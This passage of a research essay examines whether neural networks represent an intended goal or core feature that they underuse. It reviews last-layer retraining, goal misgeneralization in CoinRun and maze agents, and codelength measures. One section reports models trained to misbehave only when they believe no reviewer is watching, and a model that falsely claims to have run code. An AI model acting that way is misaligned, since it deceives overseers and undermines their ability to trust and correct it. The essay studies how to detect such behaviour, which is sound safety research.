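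Even the successes need careful interpretation, because control networks with no reason to learn about the bottom pictures sometimes did about as well. The researchers trained these networks on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer for the bottom pictures. They reached 92.5 percent on the handwritten 7s and 9s, 92.1 percent on clothing and 61.4 percent on vehicles. On clothing and vehicles, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full images with a perfect shortcut. Features for reading a 0 or a 1 are apparently general enough to tell a coat from a dress. Training with the core feature present made a clear difference only for the handwritten digits, where those networks reached about 99 percent, compared with 92 percent for the controls.

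*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows more precisely what a network learns when a shortcut only partly determines the label. It also combines handwritten digits with photographs, but uses four labels: automobile, truck, cat and dog. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other digit only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrowed the answer to two labels, and the network needed the photograph only to tell a vehicle from an animal.

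The network learned to use the digit to narrow the answer to two classes and the photograph to choose between them. In tests where any digit could appear with any photograph, it answered "automobile" or "cat" for 99.73 percent of images with a 1. When the photograph next to a 1 showed a dog, it answered "cat" 99 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy was 49.24 percent. Retraining the last layer raised this to 68.12 percent, only about half of the way to the 87.75 percent that a network trained on the photographs alone reached.

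Yet even before retraining, the network distinguished vehicles from animals with 96.83 percent accuracy, close to the 98.30 percent of the network trained on photographs. It had learned the part of the core feature that training required, but only some of the part that the digit made unnecessary. Du suggests that information about the finer distinction may get lost in the intermediate layers. The results show that a network can learn only part of a core feature, though the datasets are artificial and Du warns that such clean hierarchies may be hard to find in practice.

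A perfect shortcut doesn't always have this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images of digits in which the label was one of five pairs of digits and colour was the spurious feature. When colour matched the label perfectly, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to 77.3 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for a network trained without the correlation.

Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that Hermann and Lampinen, in *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), found networks that failed to represent some predictive features. Hermann and Lampinen used different synthetic datasets, and they too tried to decode the features from the networks' activations at several strengths of correlation. Their negative results therefore can't be explained by a failure to look beyond the networks' answers. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that such cases can be constructed, but that networks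 do learn the core feature in many challenging practical ones.

### When the labels are noisy

In Waterbirds the bird always determines the label, while the background disagrees with the label 5 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues argue that last-layer retraining works there because the bird is more reliable than the background. In practice people mislabel images, so the core feature can also disagree with the label, perhaps more often than the spurious feature does.

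They analyse a simple linear network. In their model the core feature predicts a numerical label with random error of standard deviation $\eta_{\text{core}}$, and the spurious feature tracks the label with error $\eta_{\text{spu}}$. In the test environment, the spurious feature is pure noise. The combination that best fits the training data gives the core feature a share

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

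of the weight and the spurious feature the rest.

Suppose the network has room for only one feature, which mixes the two in these proportions. If $\eta_{\text{core}}=1$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}=2$, then $\alpha=0.8$. Multiplying the mixed feature by 1.25 restores the core part to full strength and leaves the spurious part with a weight of 0.25. If the two values are swapped, $\alpha=0.2$. Restoring the core part then means multiplying by 5, which gives the spurious part, which is only noise in the test, a weight of 4. Any weight the new last layer gives the mixed feature therefore leaves either too little signal or too much noise. For larger linear networks, Ye and colleagues prove that last-layer retraining comes close to the best possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, and can fall far short when it is much larger.

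They then tested the prediction on real networks by flipping labels. On Dominoes images, starting from ImageNet features, ordinary training raised the accuracy of a new last layer by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was the less noisy one, but lowered it by up to 12 points when the core feature was the noisier one. On Waterbirds, training raised accuracy by 1.81 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10 percent of the labels flipped. Training can therefore degrade a core feature the network already had, as well as fail to teach one it lacked.

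Ye and colleagues' condition gives another way to understand the perfect shortcut. A spurious feature that always matches the label has no noise, so the core feature can't be less noisy.

### Why training may reach the core feature late or never

The amount of training also matters, because networks learn some features sooner than others. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters*, where each input was a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten particular entries and the spurious feature was the product of four others. A network learns the product of four much sooner.

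Let $\lambda$ be the share of training examples in which the two features agree. A network that has learned only the spurious feature, with the right degree of confidence, gives the correct label a probability of $\lambda$ when the features agree and $1-\lambda$ when they disagree. The average error left for training to correct is

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

A network that has learned nothing has an average error of one half, so learning the shortcut multiplies the push towards the core feature by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. That factor is 0.19 when $\lambda=0.95$, about 0.04 when $\lambda=0.99$, and zero when $\lambda=1$, because a perfect shortcut leaves no errors. An imperfect shortcut slows the learning of the core feature because it removes most of the errors that would drive that learning.

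When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature, even at $\lambda=0.99$. With limited data, learning it late lowered their final accuracy. The networks kept the spurious feature after they had learned the core one, with the two represented in largely separate sets of neurons. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons for the spurious feature.

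Recent theoretical results are mostly consistent with this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a network initially learns the spurious feature faster if that feature is sufficiently strong and sufficiently common compared with the core one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) goes further and follows a small network through all of training. In its model, the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples.

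They prove that if this fraction is small enough, shrinking towards zero as the number of inputs grows, the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut works and almost always wrong when the shortcut fails. This happens even after about as much training as would be enough to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut. The theorem doesn't rule out that the network eventually learns the rule, and LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that it does when the fraction of exceptions stays constant.

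### Where the claim stands, and what a new last layer measures

The claim that networks often learn a core feature but underuse it has held up well for cases where the shortcut sometimes fails in training, the labels are reasonably clean, and the network has enough data and training time. Pretraining can supply the feature even where these conditions fail, although later training may damage it. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues concluded more broadly that the problem of spurious correlations lay in the weights networks assign to their features, not in the features themselves. That is too broad as a general rule, as their own results without pretraining already showed. LaBonte and Muthukumar wrote in 2026 that last-layer retraining assumes a network learns both core and shortcut features, and that this assumption still lacks theoretical justification.

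Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that last-layer retraining helps even when the retraining data are as unbalanced as the original training data. They varied the balance of both datasets and found significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data. Someone who retrained the last layer on unbalanced data could therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the core feature.

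Hill and colleagues also found that retraining only the last layer on data with a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with the same balance. The correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and the toxic comments. This suggests that the features were about as useful after unbalanced training as they would have been after balanced training. But all of the networks were pretrained, so these experiments don't show where the features came from.

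A low score after retraining is harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to correct the tendency of ImageNet networks to judge objects by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted in an image, an ordinary network followed the shape in 21.4 percent of cases. Fitting a new last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4 percent. The frozen features may have contained too little information about shape, or a linear layer may have been unable to separate that information from texture.

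Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found an example of the second problem in Dominoes images with cars and trucks. Many image networks average each feature over all positions in the image just before the last layer. Before this averaging, core and spurious information were often separable by position, because the photograph and the digit are in different places. Afterwards, the same activation responded to both, and no choice of last-layer weights could keep one and drop the other completely.

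To measure how much a network relied on each half of the image, they swapped one half at a time for the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. If $E_{\text{core}}$ and $E_{\text{spu}}$ are the changes from swapping the photograph and the digit, the share due to the core feature is

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}},$$

averaged over images. It was 69.9 percent after ordinary training and 81.6 percent after last-layer retraining. When they replaced the averaging with a small module that learns which positions to attend to, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced data, the share rose to 95.2 percent. A network trained without any spurious correlation scored 95.6 percent. So last-layer retraining may understate what the earlier layers had learned, although a module with more freedom can also learn more from the balanced data.

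This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that largely separate neurons represent core and spurious features. For images, they fitted a separate last layer to each feature and found that few neurons had large weights in both. Chew and Wang instead changed the images and measured how the activations changed. Both results could be right, since two fitted layers can put large weights on different neurons even if each of those neurons responds to both features.

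The regression that fits the new last layer also has a bias. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show that linear classifiers fitted to a network's activations favour the directions in which those activations vary most. A spurious feature that produces large differences between images can therefore get too much weight. They reduce this bias by whitening the activations, or transforming them to vary equally in every direction. Kirichenko and colleagues rescaled each activation separately, which doesn't equalise the variation in directions that combine several activations, so their new last layer could still give too little weight to a core feature that causes only small changes spread over many activations.

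## From features to goals: the argument premise by premise

The results on image classifiers suggest an argument about goals, with four premises:

1. Networks often learn core features that they don't rely on.
2. The intended goal stands to the proxy goal as a core feature stands to a spurious one.
3. Whatever light retraining recovers from a network was there before the retraining.
4. Designers can give whatever is there control over the network's behaviour.

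If all four premises hold, a model that pursues a proxy goal will often also represent the intended goal, and its designers can use that representation to correct the model.

Premise 1 holds for many image classifiers, mainly those whose shortcut sometimes failed in training. The step from classifying birds to collecting coins depends on premises 2 and 3. The comparison between goals and features gives a reason to expect that agents nobody has examined have a hidden representation of the intended goal. If the claim about light retraining holds, successfully retraining a particular agent is evidence of what it represented beforehand, even if the comparison with features is poor. Premise 4 concerns methods of correction and could fail even if the other three hold.

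### Where a goal is located in an agent

An image classifier's features all feed into one linear layer. Relying on the background therefore means putting large weights on the activations that track it, and researchers know which weights to change. But an agent has to recognise objects, estimate future reward and choose moves, and its goal may involve all three.

PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, is structured much like the classifier, because its learned reward model is separate from its models of the world. If such an agent pursued a proxy, its designers could replace the reward model and keep the rest. But a single-network agent could, as Ngo and colleagues point out, represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, and it would then have no separate reward model to replace.

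Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic in the CoinRun agent learned different proxies. The actor, which picks the moves, learned to go right, while the critic learned to value the end of the level. So there is no single answer to which goal the agent learned. Giving the critic a new final layer that values coins wouldn't change the trained agent's moves, because the critic plays no part in picking them.

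An actor, like a classifier, usually ends in a linear layer, which turns activations into a score for each move, and researchers can retrain that layer in the same way. But the new layer is harder to learn for an actor, because the right move towards a coin depends on where the coin is and on the gaps and enemies in between, whereas "waterbird" is the right answer for every waterbird. A linear layer can't work out a route, so if earlier layers haven't computed which move leads to the coin, retraining the last layer could fail even when some activations track the coin's position perfectly. Failed retraining is therefore weaker evidence of a missing representation in an agent than in a classifier.

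### What reward requires an agent to represent

Training pushes a policy to represent something only if doing so helps it earn reward. Because the coin was always at the far right during training, the CoinRun agent could earn full reward without detecting it.

The same is true of a classifier whose shortcut never fails, so this isn't really a difference between goals and features. But it means the agent is more like the classifiers with a perfect shortcut, which learned some core features and missed others, than like the classifiers that provide the best evidence for premise 1.

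The coin seems to have slightly affected the CoinRun agent's moves, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it, since such a policy would still run into some coins by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than that. However, it might have reacted the same way to any unfamiliar object in its path.

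In other environments, the agent can't earn reward without representing the target. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze to collect keys and open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When they reversed the proportions, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent must be able to detect chests, because it could never have earned reward otherwise, but it mistakenly prioritizes the keys.

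Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. They trained the agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and then tested it in 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues note that the training had contained enough information to distinguish the intended goal from collecting shields, since the agent had earned points for apples and never for shields. Its behaviour in the long episodes fell between the two goals, as it collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent pursuing only shields would have.

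The comparison with features therefore works well for the apples and chests, where training required the agent to find the intended target but left it with the wrong priorities. It works much less well for the coin, which the agent never needed to find.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment that resembles an imperfect shortcut. The reward was a piece of cheese, which in training was always in a region around the upper right corner. When the region was a single square, the agent learned to go to the corner. As they enlarged the region, the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can thus keep a proxy that training regularly penalizes, much as classifiers keep relying on backgrounds that are sometimes misleading.

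### An agent's moves select its training data

A classifier trains on the same images whatever answers it gives, but an agent's actions determine which situations it learns from. As a result, the agent can miss situations in which two goals would require different actions.

Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that earns reward by chopping trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left, so the best policy is to spare them when they are scarce. The agent learned continually in a world that never reset. While it was bad at chopping, getting better always earned it more reward. By the time its reward peaked, it was chopping well enough to destroy nearly all the trees in most copies of the world, and it then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, the agent drove them extinct and could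 never recover.

Until the trees ran out, this agent had little experience of situations where faster chopping was a mistake. An agent that pursues a proxy may avoid situations where the proxy fails, so a correlation that is imperfect in the world can be nearly perfect in the agent's experience. The effect can't have been very strong in CoinRun, since placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels was enough to improve the agent greatly.

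### What pretraining on text supplies

Pretraining on human writing can give a language model concepts that a CoinRun agent, which starts from random weights, never encounters. The Waterbirds networks similarly got most of their useful features from pretraining on ImageNet. For language models, the case for a hidden representation of the intended goal rests more on pretraining than on a general tendency of networks to learn features they don't use.

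A small experiment supports the idea that pretraining affects which rule a model later learns. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small language models on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count the letter "b", often using strings that contained exactly one more "b" than "a". A model could do well on these strings by counting each "a" and adding one. When only 0.1 percent of the letter-counting examples in pretraining involved counting "b", the fine-tuned models generally did well only on strings where this trick worked. When the share was much higher, they also learned to count "b" in strings where the trick failed, provided the fine-tuning data included some strings of that kind.

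But text also describes many proxies. A model that has a concept of what its user wants probably also has concepts of what a grader will approve and what will pass a test. With so many concepts available, a short retraining might produce almost any simple behaviour. If it produced the intended behaviour, that would show that the model had the right concept, but not that the model had connected this concept with its task before the retraining.

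### Turning quick tuning into a measurement

Shah and colleagues say a model has a capability if tuning can bring it out quickly compared with learning it from scratch. This criterion is a natural starting point for the claim about light retraining, but they call it provisional and give no numbers for how quick the tuning must be or how well the model must then perform.

Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires the capability to achieve the intended goal, so anyone who applies it to an agent already assumes that quick tuning would get the agent to achieve that goal. The capabilities they list for their examples are skills such as dodging monsters or doing arithmetic, which a model could have without representing what the skills are for.

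The comparison with learning from scratch can become a measurement. Fix a training method and a level of accuracy $a$, and let $n_M(a)$ be the number of examples that model $M$ needs to reach it. If $n_0(a)$ is the number that an untrained network of the same design needs, the speed-up is

$$\frac{n_0(a)}{n_M(a)}.$$

An untrained network is a weak baseline, however. Any network that has learned to detect edges and moving objects will probably learn to find coins sooner than one with random weights, even if its training included no coins. A network trained on unrelated data would be a stronger baseline, and one trained in exactly the same way but without the feature in question would be better still.

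This example and its numbers are invented. Researchers take an agent that runs past coins to the wall, replace its last layer, and freeze the rest. They train the new layer on 400 screens, each labelled with the direction that leads to the coin, left or right. On new screens, the new layer chooses the correct direction 90 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They repeat the procedure with an untrained network, and with an agent that was rewarded for reaching the wall on the same levels with the coins removed.

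| Screens used for retraining | Agent trained with coins | Agent trained without coins | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 200 | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| 400 | 90% | 90% | 55% |

The agent's 90 percent is strong evidence that playing the game gave it features that help to locate a coin, since the untrained network reached 55 percent. But the other agent also reached 90 percent, so the result is no evidence that training with coins taught the agent anything about them. Features for spotting crates and enemies may also be enough to locate a small round object, much as features for reading digits were enough to tell coats from dresses.

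The information that retraining recovered was "there before" in both agents, in the sense that their frozen activations contained enough to locate the coin. But we can only determine whether this information came from learning about coins by making a comparison with the agent trained without them.

The earlier rows are more informative than the last. The agent trained with coins reached 80 percent after 25 screens, whereas the agent trained without them needed 100. This difference is some evidence that coins affected what the first agent learned.

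Small gaps between curves may be due to chance. Suppose that the agent trained without coins had scored 88 percent at the end and the other agent 90 percent, and that the researchers tested both on the same 200 screens. McNemar's test, a standard check, uses only the screens that one agent got right and the other got wrong. If the better agent was right on 12 of these screens and the other on 8, the test statistic is $(12-8)^2/(12+8)=0.8$, far below the 3.84 that researchers usually require. With 1,000 screens and the same proportions, the numbers are 60 and 40 and the statistic is 4.0, slightly above that threshold.

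Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use this test to check a method for deciding how much data such comparisons need. They run a small pilot study, then recommend enough training data to keep each probe's theoretical error to at most half the gap seen in the pilot. In their case studies, the recommended amounts always gave at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The theory is weaker, because the formula multiplies the number of weights by the number of values each can take, when it should raise the second number to the power of the first, so the recommended amounts are better treated as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee.

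### Codelength

Researchers often want to summarize a learning curve in one number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose using the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

Imagine that Alice has the activations $x$ and the labels $y$ for $n$ examples, and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S=n$. For the first block, they have nothing to learn from, so with $K$ possible labels each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits. They then both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, so a label costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability and many if the probe gave it a low one. They retrain after every block. If $p_i$ stands for the predictions of the probe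 trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\!\left(y_{t_i+1},\ldots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1},\ldots,x_{t_{i+1}}\right).$$

If a probe becomes accurate after a few examples, each later label takes few bits to encode, so a short code means that the labels are easy to learn from the activations.

For the invented agents, suppose that Alice sends blocks ending at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 screens, and that each probe's confidence equals its accuracy. Each label then takes about 0.47 bits with a probe that is 90 percent accurate, 0.72 bits with one that is 80 percent accurate, and 1 bit with one that guesses. The total is about 214 bits for the agent trained with coins, 288 for the agent trained without them and 399 for the untrained network. Sending the labels without a probe would take 400 bits. Codelength therefore distinguishes the two trained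 agents, even though their final accuracy is the same.

Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their baseline was a copy of ELMo with random weights above the layer that represents individual words. On the task of labelling each word's part of speech, a probe on the first layer above the words reached 97.8 percent accuracy with the real model and 95.7 percent with the baseline. The difference in code length was much clearer, at 192,000 bits for the real model and 294,000 for the baseline. The baseline was still partly trained, because it kept ELMo's word representations, and a probe on those alone reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

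Codelength can also expose a probe that has memorized its labels. On the layer for individual words, the probe was more accurate when each word had a random label (96.3 percent) than when it had the real one (93.7 percent), but the codelength was 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones.

The measure is fallible. Voita and Titov also computed codelength with a second method, which includes the bits needed to send the probe itself. The two methods' results mostly match, but they differ for ELMo's second layer on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Sending labels in blocks took 55,000 bits with the real model and 65,000 with the baseline, while the other method gave the baseline a slightly shorter code.

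### How much information retraining adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the same idea to fine-tuning, to distinguish bringing out an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. They start with the codelength of the training labels and subtract what the labels would have cost if the final model had encoded them all:

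$$\text{EDL}=\text{codelength}-n\cdot L_{\text{test}},$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average cost per label on new examples. What remains, the excess description length, measures how much the model had to absorb from the training data to reach its final performance.

In the invented example, the excess is about 27 bits for the agent trained with coins and 100 for the agent trained without them. For the untrained network it is only 1 or 2 bits, because that network learned almost nothing. A small excess can therefore mean either that a model needed very little help or that the help didn't work, so only models that end up performing equally well can be compared. *Bits That Count* reports that, when final performance is equal, bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it. A few bits from a single example can sometimes be enough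 for a model to reach a large share of its best performance.

Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can be so informative. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts the next label. The learner gives that label a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the label carries $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information, and only one rule remains afterwards. An agent that had learned both "go to the coin" and "go to the wall" would need only one level with a misplaced coin to tell which rule its designers wanted, while an agent with no rule about coins would have to build one from many examples.

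Three of their other results matter for testing goals. Learning a rule that saves $\Delta$ bits on a fraction $\pi$ of inputs improves the average by only $\pi\Delta$, so when misplaced coins are rare, researchers have to measure performance on the levels that contain them. Early gains in fine-tuning may also come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Finally, the excess depends on the training method. A different learning rate can change it for the same model and data, so the model and its baselines have to be trained the same way. The paper supports these points with proofs and simplified models of learning, which Donoway and colleagues describe as conceptual illustrations.

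Researchers can also limit how many of a model's parameters the retraining may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95 percent. A few dozen parameters seem too few to hold a new skill, so training them probably brings out one the model already had. By this standard, the new last layer in the Waterbirds experiments was a fairly large change, with a weight for each of 2,048 activations.

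### How light the retraining has to be

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of limit on models whose hidden behaviour they knew. They trained five language models to misbehave only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that never misbehaved. Ten standard methods of provoking bad behaviour produced it at indistinguishable rates in the five models and their controls.

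Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the instructions that normally triggered it. They updated only a random fraction of the weights in a small add-on to the network. For most behaviours, the two models differed most when 3 to 10 percent of these weights were updated. The model with the hidden behaviour then adopted it much more readily than its control. With too few weights updated, neither model learned the behaviour, and with too many, both did.

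This is direct evidence that we need a baseline to interpret premise 3. After enough retraining, a model that had the behaviour looks the same as one that didn't have it.

Light retraining can also fail to reveal something that is present. Kane and colleagues updated 5 percent of the weights in a model with a hidden habit of leaving lists of tasks unfinished. The model still struggled to show the habit, as did the four models that had never had it. The researchers suspect that the format of the task caused the difficulty.

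The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Fine-tuning only 5 percent of the add-on's weights on false claims about running code produced 64 percent of the effect of updating all of them, while doing the same for the other two behaviours produced none of the effect.

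The models in these experiments already showed the behaviours in some contexts. An agent that pursues a proxy may never have pursued the intended goal where the two conflict, so a test of its goals would have to detect something less developed. The models could also have produced all of these behaviours if asked, so the speed of learning revealed a tendency more than a capability. Kane and colleagues caution that they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

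### What fine-tuning changes inside a network

Jain and colleagues examined what fine-tuning had changed inside their letter-counting models. Where a model had learned to count b by counting a and adding one, they could restore its ability to count a by removing 5 to 15 neurons, and its performance on b fell at the same time. In most cases a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. They describe the change as a "wrapper", a small addition on top of an ability that remains intact. These results are for low learning rates, and fine-tuning at a higher rate sometimes damaged the old ability.

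If fine-tuning usually changes so little, a short round of it probably didn't build an ability that appears afterwards. Jain and colleagues tested this by training the models to count a again. A control that had only ever learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Models whose pretraining had included plenty of examples about b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had seen very few took about 3,000, a modest advantage over the control.

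They repeated the experiment with models that write short children's stories. They used several methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12 percent of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56 percent of its stories and the control in 31 percent. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44 percent, and after 3,000 steps the control was slightly ahead, at 81 percent compared with 75.

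Someone who looked only at the final results would have concluded that both models had known about twists all along, or that neither had. Nearly all of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on very few stories. But the models' prediction errors on stories with twists support the same conclusion as the percentages. The fine-tuned models' errors fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

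Reinforcement learning researchers have a similar debate about whether training adds abilities or selects among existing ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5 percent of the time. Training seems to have raised the probability of correct solutions that the model could already produce. *Select and Improve* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning mostly selected among reasoning patterns from pretraining, and it observed no new ones.

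Longer training may do more than select among answers the model could already produce. In a separate experiment, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that after accuracy seemed to level off, 2,000 more steps raised it from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that about a third of the mathematical reasoning work it covered reported improvements even when models could make many attempts. Such improvements are harder to explain by selection alone.

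Researchers could test for goals without retraining an agent by running it many times in levels where the coin is out of place and counting how often it goes for the coin. This test also needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, and with 64 attempts it might collect one in almost every level. The invisible coin that Langosco and colleagues used provides the right baseline.

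## Two game-playing agents examined from the inside

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes and to play CoinRun, and researchers have since looked inside agents for both games. The maze agent keeps track of the cheese and goes to it quite often. The evidence on whether CoinRun agents keep track of coins is mixed.

### How often the maze agent reaches the cheese

The maze agent starts in the bottom left corner and sees a small picture of the whole maze. Reaching the cheese earns it 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen versions of the agent, each with the cheese confined to a different region, from the top-right square alone to the top-right 15×15 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the 5×5 version, a network with 3.5 million parameters.

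These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner often start the same and separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes, then excluded those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the 5×5 training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time.

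This agent goes to the cheese in most of these new mazes, to the corner in many others, and to neither in a few, so it isn't an example of a system that represents the intended goal but never acts on it. How often it reaches the cheese depends heavily on where the cheese is. It very rarely succeeds in large mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner.

Three distances predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent will reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it will. The agent is less likely to reach cheese that is far from the top-right corner or far from the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line. The straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that compares route lengths, since walls can make the route to a nearby square long. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it.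 The evidence for this is fairly weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The agent's convolutional network arranges the activations in its earlier layers as grids called channels. Each channel is a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues looked at how these channels changed when they moved the cheese, and picked out 11 whose activations followed it.

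To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing the channels' activations with those recorded in another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there.

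Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's preferred action at the decision square 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place. The 11 percent shows that the channels also carry other information about the maze. The 40 percent doesn't measure how often the agent's choice depends on the cheese, since the same first move often leads towards both positions. The comparison is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's position, and the network itself had produced the replacement values in a real maze.

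A less selective measurement gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the 11 channels, the average change was 1.26 percent when the cheese's position was random and 0.88 percent when it was the same. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Only the selected channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed, but the researchers acknowledge that the difference was smaller than they would expect if the channels simply tracked the cheese. This may be partly because most squares in a maze offer little choice.

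They also tried to redirect the agent by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a strength they had tuned, often made the agent ignore the real cheese and head for that activation's location on the map. This didn't work for every location, and it worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, they took the direct route of $t$ steps to a target square and computed

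$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step $i$. This is an average probability per step, so it doesn't automatically penalize distant targets. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These numbers sound high, but an agent with a constant probability of 0.647 per step would follow a ten-step route without a mistake only 1.3 percent of the time, and one with 0.695 only 2.6 percent of the time. (It could still turn back after a mistake.) Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of detecting the cheese and acting on it.

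The channels could represent where the cheese is, or something closer to a motivation to go there. Another experiment favours the first interpretation. Mini and colleagues recorded all the activations at this layer for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in many mazes the agent behaved just as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to turn towards it. If the difference encoded how strongly to seek the cheese, we might expect adding it to have some effect, although the network may already have been responding as strongly as it could.

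What the experiments reveal is therefore knowledge of the target, and not of the designers' intent.

### Where the wrong direction comes from

If the network represents the cheese's position halfway through, something in a later layer must explain why the agent sometimes goes to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a final project from the ARENA training program, examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. It starts with two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the agent has to go up to get the cheese in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 was much more active in the first maze, and its activity was generally high in other mazes when the way to the cheese was up. Channel 73 was its counterpart for going right.

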